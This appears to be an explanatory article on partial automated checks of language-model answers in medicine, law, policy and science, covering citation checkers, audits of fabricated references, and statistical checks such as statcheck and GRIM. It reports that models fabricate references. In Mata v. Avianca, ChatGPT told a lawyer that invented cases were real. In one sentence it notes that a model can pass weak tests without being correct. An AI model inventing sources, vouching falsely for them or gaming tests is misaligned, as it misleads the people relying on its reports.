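# Partial mechanical checks in medicine, law, policy and science, and the expert work they leave

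## What can be checked when no proof or test can settle the answer?

No computer procedure can settle whether an answer in medicine, law, public policy or open-ended science is right, so correctness usually rests on the judgement of experts, who are slow and expensive. When people use large language models, AI systems that write text in reply to a request, in these fields, researchers apply partial checks to the output. A partial check is an automated test of one property of an answer, such as whether a cited source exists or whether two figures agree. An answer can pass such a check and still be wrong as a whole. Partial checks can take over some of the experts' work. They can also shift it, for instance from grading answers to writing the standard that a machine applies.

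Programmers and mathematicians have a better check, called executable ground truth, which is a procedure that a computer can run to settle whether an answer is correct. If a language model writes a function that computes income tax, a programmer can list two hundred incomes with the tax owed on each, run the function on all of them, and know within seconds whether it returns the right amounts. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. Developers also use such procedures to train models, by rewarding each answer that passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions with a database behind them as suitable domains.

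Even there, a model can find a program that passes weak tests without being correct, as the same guide notes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that rewards of this kind capture only a narrow notion of quality, which leaves out safety and tone. Still, the tests can check what they cover without an expert being called each time.

A doctor checking a treatment recommendation cannot treat the same patient twice, once with the drug and once without. Randomised trials come closest, but they measure averages over groups, and many questions never reach a trial. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts checked health claims from Reddit against summaries of randomised trials. The study found four reasons why a claim may have no trial behind it: the claim names no intervention, the trial would harm its participants, the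 trial is impractical, or its result would be of little use to medicine. One Reddit user, for example, wondered whether grapefruit changes how epilepsy drugs work. No randomised trial has examined that combination, and one may not be possible.

A legal memo explains how the law applies to a client's facts and what the client should do. A court may never rule on the question, and a client who gets sound advice can still lose. A policy brief combines a forecast with a choice about whose interests should count for more. A government adopts only one option, so nobody observes what the others would have done, and no observation could settle the choice of priorities.

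Scientific interpretation differs from the other cases because a computer can run the analysis and return an estimate, but the run doesn't show whether the analyst chose the right variables or statistical model. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy and reached widely different estimates. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that AI agents also failed to settle on a single best analysis, and argues that many empirical questions have no uniquely best one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), giving agents different personas was enough to produce different and often opposing conclusions from the same data.

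These cases are hard to check for different reasons. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The diet can still be tested, but no amount of testing can check the priorities in a policy brief. A commenter on the forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* makes much the same distinction, and expects AI to take over tasks that merely need a lot of time or resources to check much sooner than those that can't be checked.

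### Four kinds of partial check

Partial checks differ in how much judgement they need, and lookup needs the least. Software searches a database for a cited trial, statute or court case. A successful lookup shows only that the source exists, or that the claim can be traced to some evidence. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) reports that 93% of the visible claims in its system's articles can be traced to evidence, and states that this figure does not measure whether the claims are true.

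Arithmetic checks test whether the numbers in an answer can all be right at once. If ten people each gave a whole-number rating, their average cannot be 3.47. Software can detect this error without knowing what the people rated, but the check misses wrong numbers that are consistent with one another.

A support check tests whether a source backs the claim attached to it, so a person or program has to read the source. For example, the source may report an effect in men under 60 while the claim is about adults in general, and the checker must decide whether that difference matters.

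Criterion checks need the most judgement, because they test whether the answer does what experts asked of it. A criterion is one requirement, such as "names the main risk of the treatment", and is normally marked met or not met. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria used to score an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the growing use of rubrics in training to a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks, where software could not determine whether an answer was correct.

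The four kinds of check also differ in what can carry them out. A deterministic check uses fixed rules or database lookup and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A model grader is a language model that judges whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Deterministic checks suit lookup and arithmetic, while support and criterion checks mostly need a model grader or a person. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use websites, deterministic checks are cheap and exactly reproducible but break easily when carelessly written, while model graders can handle meaning but cost more and vary from run to run.

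Fixed rules tend to be more accurate than a model grader when they can check the relevant fact. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks that AI agents had carried out in ordinary software. The fixed rules matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model grader matched it on 95. The rules could inspect the application's state directly, whereas the grader had to infer it from screenshots.

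Outside code and mathematics, fixed rules can seldom settle the answer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built executable checks for texts from several fields and counted how many texts each check applied to. They could compare the final answer with a key for 46% of solutions on a mathematics forum. Only 11 to 13% of public comments on proposed US regulations cited any legal authority that could be looked up. The check that compared stated revenue and earnings with official filings applied to 0.6% of company press releases. A legal memo would surely cite more law than a public comment, so the figure for comments is not an estimate for memos.

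The same study shows that a program's name can misdescribe what it measures. One program was labeled as a test of classical plot structure and causality in fiction, but it computed the story's length, the number of paragraphs and the density of verb endings. Its verdicts are perfectly repeatable, but it does not measure causality.

### A recommendation in five sentences

In this example, a language model recommends a drug for an 82-year-old woman who has had a stroke, to prevent another. The drug, the trial and the figures below are invented. The table shows what each kind of check can cover.

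| Sentence | Lookup | Arithmetic | Support | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Halden trial compared drug A with placebo in 4,000 adults who had had a stroke. | Yes | Yes, with sentence 2 | Yes | No |
| 2. Over three years, 160 of 2,000 patients on placebo had another stroke, against 120 of 2,000 on drug A, a relative reduction of 25%. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. The benefit was similar in patients over 75. | No | No | Yes | No |
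| 4. Drug A can cause serious bleeding, so ask about earlier bleeds before the first dose. | No | No | First half only | Yes |
| 5. This patient should start drug A today. | No | No | No | Form only |

Lookup confirms that the trial exists. Arithmetic confirms that the two groups add up to 4,000 and that a fall from 8% to 6% is a reduction of a quarter. A support check finds the counts, the result for older patients and the bleeding risk in the trial report. The answer meets two criteria, "names the main risk" and "states what to ask before treatment". Its last sentence meets a third, "gives a clear recommendation", and would do so whether it recommended for or against treatment.

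A recommendation can pass every check, with every statement of fact in it true, and still be the wrong decision. Suppose the woman also has advanced cancer and a few months to live. The trial found two fewer strokes per hundred patients over three years. She will not live long enough to get most of that benefit, but the risk of bleeding begins with the first dose. A doctor who knew her would probably advise against the drug.

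An expert could have added the criterion "weighs life expectancy against the time the drug needs to work", and a model grader might then have caught the error. But the expert would have had to foresee the point, which is a large part of deciding the case. The expert would still be doing that work, only before the answer is written instead of after.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) argues that checking only the final action can reward a model that reached the right action by a procedure that would fail if the case changed.

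### Measuring a check

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a check flags. A false alarm is a correct item that the check flags as an error. Coverage is the share of important errors that fall within what the check examines. For example, a hundred recommendations might contain fifty serious errors, ten of which are invented sources. A lookup flags nine of the ten, along with three genuine sources missing from its database. Its sensitivity to invented sources is 90%, and it has raced up three false alarms. Its coverage is only 20%, because the other forty errors are of kinds it doesn't examine. A developer could truthfully advertise the 90%, but a hospital would also want to know that the lookup missed forty-one of the fifty serious errors.

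Checks that catch more errors often raise more false alarms. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested several detectors on language models' statements about chemistry. On formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the deterministic checker caught 31% of the errors. Another method, which samples eight answers from the model and flags a claim when they disagree, caught 67%. Only 36% of its flags were real errors, so someone would have to sort through nearly two false alarms for each error found. The deterministic checker also supplied the correct value, which the sampling method could not.

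### The four jobs that experts do

Experts set the standard, apply it, audit the automated checker and decide disputed cases. A check that relieves them of one of these jobs may leave the work in the other three unchanged, or increase it.

Setting the standard means saying in advance what a good answer contains. Physicians did this when they wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Applying the standard means marking answers against it, which is the job automation most obviously takes over.

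An audit tests whether the automated verdicts can be trusted. For *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark on financial research reports, experts reviewed a random 20% of the model grader's verdicts. One expert accepted 6,345 of them and rejected 495. For each verdict, the expert received the question, the reference answer, the model's answer, the rubric and the grader's output, so reviewing it took at least as much reading as marking the answer directly. Comparing a cheap grader with a stronger model avoids that work, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that agreement with the stronger grader does not show that the verdicts are correct.

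Disputed cases arise when experts disagree or when a software flag looks doubtful. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes adjudicators who relabel passages already labelled by medical experts, look for a relevant source and record whether it supports the earlier experts' comments. Experts also need to check software flags. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI agents proposed alternative analyses for published papers, and a coauthor with medical expertise read ten of the highest-scored cases in depth. Of the five that came from one agent, two proposed consequential changes that the expert thought were probably less defensible than the original choices, and three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

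### How far experts agree

Developers validate a model grader by comparing it with experts, so it matters how well the experts agree among themselves. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, different judges give the same verdict on the same item. Several statistics express it:

- Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict.
- F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real errors (P) with the share of real errors flagged (R), as 2PR/(P + R).
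- Intraclass correlation, for numerical scores, is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the items and not from differences between judges or noise.
- Kendall's tau, for rankings without ties, is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Percentage agreement makes judges look more reliable than they are when they give nearly every answer the same verdict. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them. Kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so these two graders would score zero, and graders in perfect agreement would score one. AC1 also corrects for chance agreement.

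Agreement among experts depends heavily on the task. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, experts reached a kappa of 0.97 on whether final answers were correct and 0.78 on individual reasoning steps. A further round settled the 255 steps they disagreed on. In *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026), experts marked which passages of clinical-trial documents reported required items, and a single expert matched the final consensus at an AC1 of 0.89.

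The clinicians in the study by Joseph and colleagues did far worse. In the last round, all five judged the same five claims from the same evidence, and kappa for their overall verdicts was 0.124. That figure needs care, partly because five claims are very few. Twenty of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", and all five experts chose that label on three claims, so at least 34 of the 50 possible pairs of verdicts matched. Kappa is low because one label dominates, so chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. The other two claims are more troubling because the experts split over whether any of the trials was relevant. On those claims, a model grader could match one expert only by contradicting another.

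## What does an automated citation check establish?

A writer who cites a source claims that it exists, that the author, title and date given are correct, that any quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the writer's sentence. The reader also assumes that the source still holds, although a journal may have retracted the study or a higher court may have overruled the judgment. Each of these can be true while the next is false. The table applies all five to the invented Halden trial from the stroke example.

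| Question | What can decide it | An error that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Database lookup | The trial exists, but the reference gives the wrong authors and year |
| Do the details match? | Lookup, with a model or a person for near misses | The details are right, but the writer made up the quotation |
| Is the quotation verbatim? | Text search, given the full text | The quotation is exact but stops before the words "in men under 60" |
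| Does the source support the claim? | A model or an expert who reads it | The trial supports the claim, but the journal has retracted it |
| Is the source still valid, and how much weight does it carry? | Lookup for recorded retractions and overrulings, an expert for the rest | The trial is sound, but this patient has only months to live |

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares five citation checkers, all of which work on the first two questions. These questions leave the least room for dispute, so if software can take over any part of citation checking, it should be this part.

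### How a checker looks up a reference

An automated checker usually receives the reference list in a PDF. A parser, often the open-source program GROBID, splits each entry into author, title, journal, year and identifier. The checker then sends the title to one or more databases. CrossRef holds records of over 140 million works registered with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article. Semantic Scholar indexes over 200 million papers, and OpenAlex combines CrossRef with PubMed and other collections. Each database returns a few candidates, which the checker compares with the reference.

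An exact comparison would reject a title for a missing hyphen, so checkers use fuzzy matching, which accepts titles that are close enough. They count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other (the Levenshtein distance), divide by the length of the longer title, and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Two large audits, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), both set the match threshold at 0.9.

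Suppose a language model cites "Aspirin for stroke prevention in women", but the closest title in the database is "Aspirin for stroke prevention in men". The titles differ by two deleted letters and the longer one has 38 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/38, or 0.95, and the checker accepts a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A real paper can also score very low. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The cited work exists, but its full title spells out the abbreviations, adds a long subtitle and runs to 150 characters, so the similarity can't exceed 0.28. Finding the work took an extensive manual search.

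Checkers differ in how they use the other fields. Abbonato (2026) describes CheckIfExist, a free web tool that queries CrossRef for three candidates and scores the best one out of 100. If the score is below 70, or the tool detects a problem such as an unfamiliar author, it also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the three author lists. When the title matches well but the authors don't, the score is the title similarity minus half the shortfall in author similarity. A reference with a perfect title and half its authors wrong gets 100 − 25 = 75 before any penalties, and the tool treats anything over 50 as existing. It lists the suspect authors separately, so the user has to read past the first verdict to see them.

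*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, a tool that compares each field of a reference separately. It first searches a store of references it has already verified, then follows any links in the reference, then queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the open web. Fixed rules compare the fields, and the check ends if all of them match one record. A reference goes to a language model only if the rules can't settle it. The tool can also label a reference "potential" when the evidence is missing or ambiguous, as with "Kate" for "Katherine" or a page range that no index records.

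### Why real references fail the lookup and false ones pass

A reference can fail an automated check because the parser misread it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from four large collections of papers, and 4.9% had no match at first. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic references, such as web pages, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again more carefully cut it to 1.54%, before a final search in Google Scholar. The method had therefore caused more than two thirds of the initial failures to match.

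Li and colleagues measured the effect of parsing more directly by giving CiteTracer the same references in two forms. It wrongly labeled 34 of 1,023 genuine references (3.3%) as hallucinated when they came from structured bibliography files, and 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when they came from PDFs. Parsers can also drop entries without warning. Sakai and colleagues found that when a reference list ran over several pages, GROBID sometimes extracted only about ten references from a paper that had fifty, so a checker couldn't flag a fake among the other forty.

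Gaps in the databases also cause false alarms. No index covers everything, and journals in languages other than English, technical reports and older books are often missing. A failed lookup may therefore mean either that the work does not exist or that nobody has indexed it.

False references can also get into the databases. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for an article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers cite the article, but it isn't in the journal's archives. They also found the same incorrect reference to a well-known machine-learning paper in 16 conference papers. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. That rule makes sense for obscure books, but a fabricated reference can also pass once enough authors have copied it.

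The hardest fakes to detect are slightly altered versions of real papers. *CiteCheck* (2026) reports that a checker that sorts references into exact, slightly wrong and badly wrong had the most trouble telling the first two apart. A database search for a wholly invented paper usually finds nothing, but a search for a real paper cited with one wrong author returns a convincing record.

### How well the checkers perform

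Badalova and Mayr took 104 references from three documents and checked each by hand. They found 71 sound and 33 fabricated or otherwise faulty, then ran five free tools on the set.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

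The two most sensitive tools flagged about half of the sound references. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the faulty ones, so on this test its flags did not help distinguish between them. It is designed for papers in the layout of one family of conferences, which may partly explain the result.

The totals also show that the two tools gave opposite verdicts on at least 39 of the 104 references. HalRef flagged at least 33 sound references (53 minus 20) that HalluCiteChecker accepted, and the same subtraction gives at least six more disagreements on the faulty ones. A lookup in one fixed database is deterministic, but the verdict depends heavily on the choice of database, parser and cutoff. With only three documents, the exact rates could easily shift, though not enough to make the tools interchangeable.

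Larger tests come from researchers evaluating their own systems. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 3,586 genuine and 2,500 artificially corrupted references, plus a second set of 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from actual manuscripts. Its system combines web search, a crawler for scholarly databases and a language model that makes the final judgement. On the manuscript references, it caught 95.1% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the genuine ones, far better than the commercial models in the comparison.

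Their two test sets disagree in an interesting way. This table gives the share of genuine references that each system wrongly flagged.

| System | Artificial set | References from manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 4% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set represents real errors well because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of the faulty references in both. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, where the results differ. GPT-5.2 had a perfect record on the artificial set but rejected almost half of the genuine references in real manuscripts.

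To test CiteTracer, Li and colleagues took genuine references and had a model corrupt one field at a time. The tool correctly labelled 97.6% of the resulting 2,450 entries as real, potential or hallucinated. They then ran it on 957 references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated, and it labelled 929 hallucinated and 28 potential. This second set contains no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate. It also includes only fakes that people had already noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to detect.

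Hallucinator caught 29 of 33 faulty references in Badalova and Mayr's study, but only 283 of 1,156 in Li and colleagues'. The results probably differ mainly because the studies counted different things as errors. Hallucinator bases its verdict on title and author, and most of Li and colleagues' corrupted entries had a wrong year, venue, DOI or page number instead. Whether missing these errors matters depends on the user, since a wrong page number is a nuisance, while an invented trial could mislead a doctor.

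Language models can be unreliable when asked directly whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2025 or earlier a hundred references, half of them valid, with web search switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best of them, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything. Newer models do better on easier material. GPT-5.5 accepted 94% of the genuine references in CiteTracer's structured files and caught 97% of the hallucinated ones. Shi and colleagues noticed that models told to search the web don't reliably do it, and that users can't see where the evidence came from. A dedicated checker can at least show the record it matched.

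### How often references are fabricated

Invalid references are very common in raw model output. Xu and colleagues asked the same 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. Half were invalid, from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. The rate rose with the supposed year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. These figures describe models told to produce a fixed number of references, which isn't how most people write papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that no model offered a formal citation unprompted in 3,030 responses.

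In the same study, requiring at least three models to produce the same reference raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6% without using a database. But Xu and colleagues observed that references that recur across runs tend to be famous papers, so this filter would probably reject obscure but relevant studies along with the fabricated ones.

Authors remove many false references before publication, but not all. Xu and colleagues ran their checker on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. They confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers. Of these citations, 603 were untraceable and 136 pointed to real works with wrong details. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from conferences on language processing and confirmed that 295 contained at least one non-existent reference.

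The largest audit of individual references covers biomedicine. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) count a reference as fabricated if its title matches no existing publication. They and their colleagues screened nearly 2.5 million open-access articles from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the yearly rates, converted in the table to papers per 10,000.

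| Audit | Period | Papers per 10,000 with a bad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security | 2020–2024 (average) | 89 |
| | 2025 | 161 |
| Sakai and colleagues, language processing | 2024 | 28 |
| | 2025 | 259 |
| Topaz and colleagues, biomedicine | 2023 | 4 |
| | 2025 | 22 |
| | Early 2026 | 36 |

All the audits found a steep rise, but the rows aren't comparable because each audit counted something different. Xu and colleagues include human slips such as a badly misremembered title, which explains why their rate was already substantial before most people used language models. Sakai and colleagues looked only at references that mention arXiv or certain conferences, and required at least two wrong details before calling a similar paper a non-match. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, is stricter still and counts a reference only if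 repeated manual searches confirm that it contains fabricated information.

How a study defines a fabricated reference can change the estimate more than tenfold. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, about 97 million out of 126 million, and confirmed suspected fakes individually. Their method misses every fake without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models came into use, and attributed the excess to fabrication. Their method could count a shift towards poorly indexed sources as fabrication. For August 2025 alone, they estimate about 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also searched. That is twice as many as Topaz and colleagues confirmed in three years. The true number probably lies between the two estimates.

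Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 such references made up 0.27% of all references in PubMed Central, 0.21% in the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. They put the total for 2025 at 146,932, assuming the trend up to August continued through December. Peer review removes few of these references. In a sample of bioRxiv papers, 85% of them were still there in the published version.

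### What a flag is worth

These rates determine how useful a checker is. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 references, of which 1% are fabricated, with a tool that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine references. The tool catches 95 of the 100 fakes and also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine references, so only 16% of its 590 flags point to a fake. The same tool gives very different results on other material.

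| Share fabricated | Fakes caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in raw model output | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.27%, as estimated for PubMed Central | 26 | 499 | 5% |

The tool in this example is a good one, with almost exactly the error rates that Shi and colleagues measured for their own system on references from manuscripts. They report that 75% of their system's flags were right, on a test set in which 14% of the references were faulty. A hospital that checks a model's answer before anyone has edited it is in the first row of the table, and the tool saves it a great deal of work. A journal that checks submissions from careful authors is nearer the last row, where most of the references the tool flags are genuine and the journal has to look them up again.

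A checker for published papers therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate. Xu and colleagues' checker achieved one by trying several databases, a web search and a second parse before flagging a reference. It flagged only 2,530 of the 2.2 million citations, but 1,301 of those were valid and another 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, so seven flags in ten were wrong. Sixteen trained research assistants needed about a month to sort the flagged citations, checking each at least twice.

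The researchers also looked for missed fakes by checking 400 citations that the tool had accepted, and found none. The sample was too small to rule out a large number of missed fakes. If 0.7% of the accepted citations had been invalid, a sample of 400 would still have contained no invalid ones about one time in sixteen. That rate would mean some 15,000 missed fakes, twenty times the number detected.

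Sorting papers by their number of flags can save labour. Sakai and colleagues had 2,950 papers with at least one reference flagged as suspicious, but only 10% of them contained a fake. The share was about 5% among papers with a single flag, 61% among those with four and 100% among those with nine or more. An editor who read only the papers with three or more flags would read 168 instead of 2,950, but would find only 96 of the 295 affected papers, because most authors who include a fabricated reference include just one or two.

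The remaining work doesn't need an expert in the subject. Research assistants can search a publisher's website for a title without knowing whether the paper's argument is any good. Automating the two lowest steps therefore mostly removes clerical work, though checking the false alarms adds some back.

A false alarm does more harm when someone acts on it. In May 2026 arXiv clarified that authors face a one-year ban if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them, according to a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm each decision and the author can appeal, so arXiv doesn't rely on a tool's output alone. Research-integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could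 enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

Sakai and colleagues advise against penalising authors for a false reference alone, because an author may have copied it in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager. So far, journals have been too lenient. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

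### Quotations and support

Checking a quotation is simple once the software has the source's full text. It removes differences in spacing, hyphenation and quotation marks, then searches for the quoted words. Getting the text is harder, because many articles are behind paywalls and older judgments may exist only as scans. A match does not show whether the quotation keeps its meaning in context. "Drug A reduced the risk of stroke" may be copied exactly from a sentence that goes on to say the reduction could be due to chance.

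*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which automates support checks for medical answers. It splits each answer into short statements, downloads the cited web pages, and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Nearly all of the pages cited would pass an existence check, because GPT-4o had found them by searching.

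The model grader agreed with a panel of doctors about 88% of the time. But if the doctors accepted 70% of the statements, a grader that accepted everything would agree with them 70% of the time. Some of the disagreements may not be the grader's errors, since doctors also disagree with each other.

*CiteGuard* (2025) reverses the task. The system receives a passage from a scientific paper with a reference removed and has to find the work that was cited. It succeeded about two thirds of the time, close to the roughly 70% that people managed on the same benchmark. The human score reflects the limits of the test as much as the strength of the system. Several papers may support the same sentence, so a person whose answer is marked wrong may still have found a paper that supports it well.

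### Court filings and government reports

In the best-known legal failure, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that relied on six judicial decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Looking up the decisions in a legal database would have prevented the failure, because the search would have found none of them. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, now offers a free tool that compares a document's citations with the group's collection of court decisions.

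Legal research products that retrieve real documents mostly avoid that error, but they can still misstate what the documents say. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main suppliers of legal databases in the United States, on more than 200 legal questions. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Some of these answers cited a real case for something the court never said, which an existence check would not catch. The rates are for 2024 versions of the tools, which their makers have since changed. Newer versions will probably still make this type of error, because retrieving a real case doesn't ensure that a model will describe it correctly.

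A Deloitte report for the Australian government on automated welfare penalties cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a real Federal Court judgment. In 2025, after an academic noticed the nonexistent works, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000. It disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. A lookup would have exposed the nonexistent works, but only a text search or a reader would have caught the invented quotation. The department said that the report's recommendations stood. Checking the references couldn't have shown whether those recommendations were right.

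The last step is to check whether a source can still be relied on. Software can do part of this by comparing every DOI in a reference list with the free database of retracted papers that Crossref distributes. But many medical findings stop being accepted without a retraction, because a larger trial contradicts them or a new guideline replaces the old one. Nobody marks the earlier paper, so noticing the change takes an expert who knows the field.

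Lawyers have used services called citators for this purpose since the nineteenth century. Shepard's and KeyCite, the two main ones in the United States, list the later decisions that mention a case and warn when one of them has overruled or criticised it. A citator would stop a lawyer from relying on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 abortion decision that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Most warnings are less decisive. A court may have rejected only one part of a judgment, or the criticism may come from a court in another state whose opinion doesn't bind the judge. The lawyer still has to read both decisions to find out whether the point she needs is still good law.

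## Which errors in a scientific paper can software find?

Researchers often copy results by hand from a statistics program into a paper, and they mistype digits, round the wrong way or take a number from the wrong row. Readers rarely have the data to check the results, but many of the numbers in a paper depend on one another, so an arithmetic check can sometimes expose an error from the text alone.

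### Recomputing a p-value

Psychologists report most results in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .04". The value of t measures how large a difference is relative to the random variation in the data. The number in brackets, the degrees of freedom, reflects the sample size. In a simple comparison of two groups, it is the number of participants minus two, so this study had 30. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below .05. Since t and the degrees of freedom determine p, a program can recompute p and compare it with the one in the paper.

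statcheck, a free program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, does this for whole papers. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, describes its four steps:

1. It converts the paper to plain text.
2. It searches the text for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), and extracts the test statistic, the degrees of freedom and the p-value.
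3. It recomputes p. A reported t of 2.20 could be anything from 2.195 to 2.205 before rounding, so the program works out a range, here from about .0358 to .0366.
4. It flags the result if the reported p doesn't fit the range.

For this example, p is about .036, so a paper that gives p = .04 or p < .05 passes. If the paper gives p = .03, statcheck flags an inconsistency. If it gives p = .06, statcheck flags a decision inconsistency, meaning the reported and recomputed values fall on opposite sides of .05. Nuijten gives the example of "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05", where the correct p is .06 and the result is not significant. She and her colleagues found at least one inconsistent p-value in roughly half of psychology papers, and in one paper in eight the error may have changed a conclusion.

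A statcheck flag doesn't show which number is wrong. According to *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the typing error could be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom just as well as in the p-value. The author has to check the original output to find out.

A mismatch may reflect a one-tailed test rather than an error. Researchers who predict the direction of a difference may use this kind of test, which halves the p-value if the prediction was right. statcheck has an optional setting that accepts any result that would be consistent after halving if the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appear anywhere in the paper. The words may refer to a different test, though, so a real error can get through.

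### Impossible means and standard deviations

The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), created by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose 28 people rate their pain in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the paper gives a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 5.19.

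GRIM works best on small samples. There are a hundred two-decimal numbers from 5.00 to 5.99, and the mean of 28 people's whole-number scores can equal only 28 of them, so GRIM would reject 72% of means typed at random. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test can't catch any errors. The same happens when 28 people each answer four questions and each score is the average of those answers, because the overall mean then rests on 112 answers.

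A mean that fails the check may still be correct. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 could have given ratings that add up to 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. The mistake would then be the failure to report the missing answer.

GRIMMER applies the same reasoning to standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their mean. If the scores are whole numbers, their squares must also add up to a whole number. For ten such scores with a mean of 3.40 and a reported standard deviation of 1.10, the squares would have to add up to about 126.5. A sum of 126 gives a standard deviation of 1.07 and a sum of 127 gives 1.13, so 1.10 is impossible.

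### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

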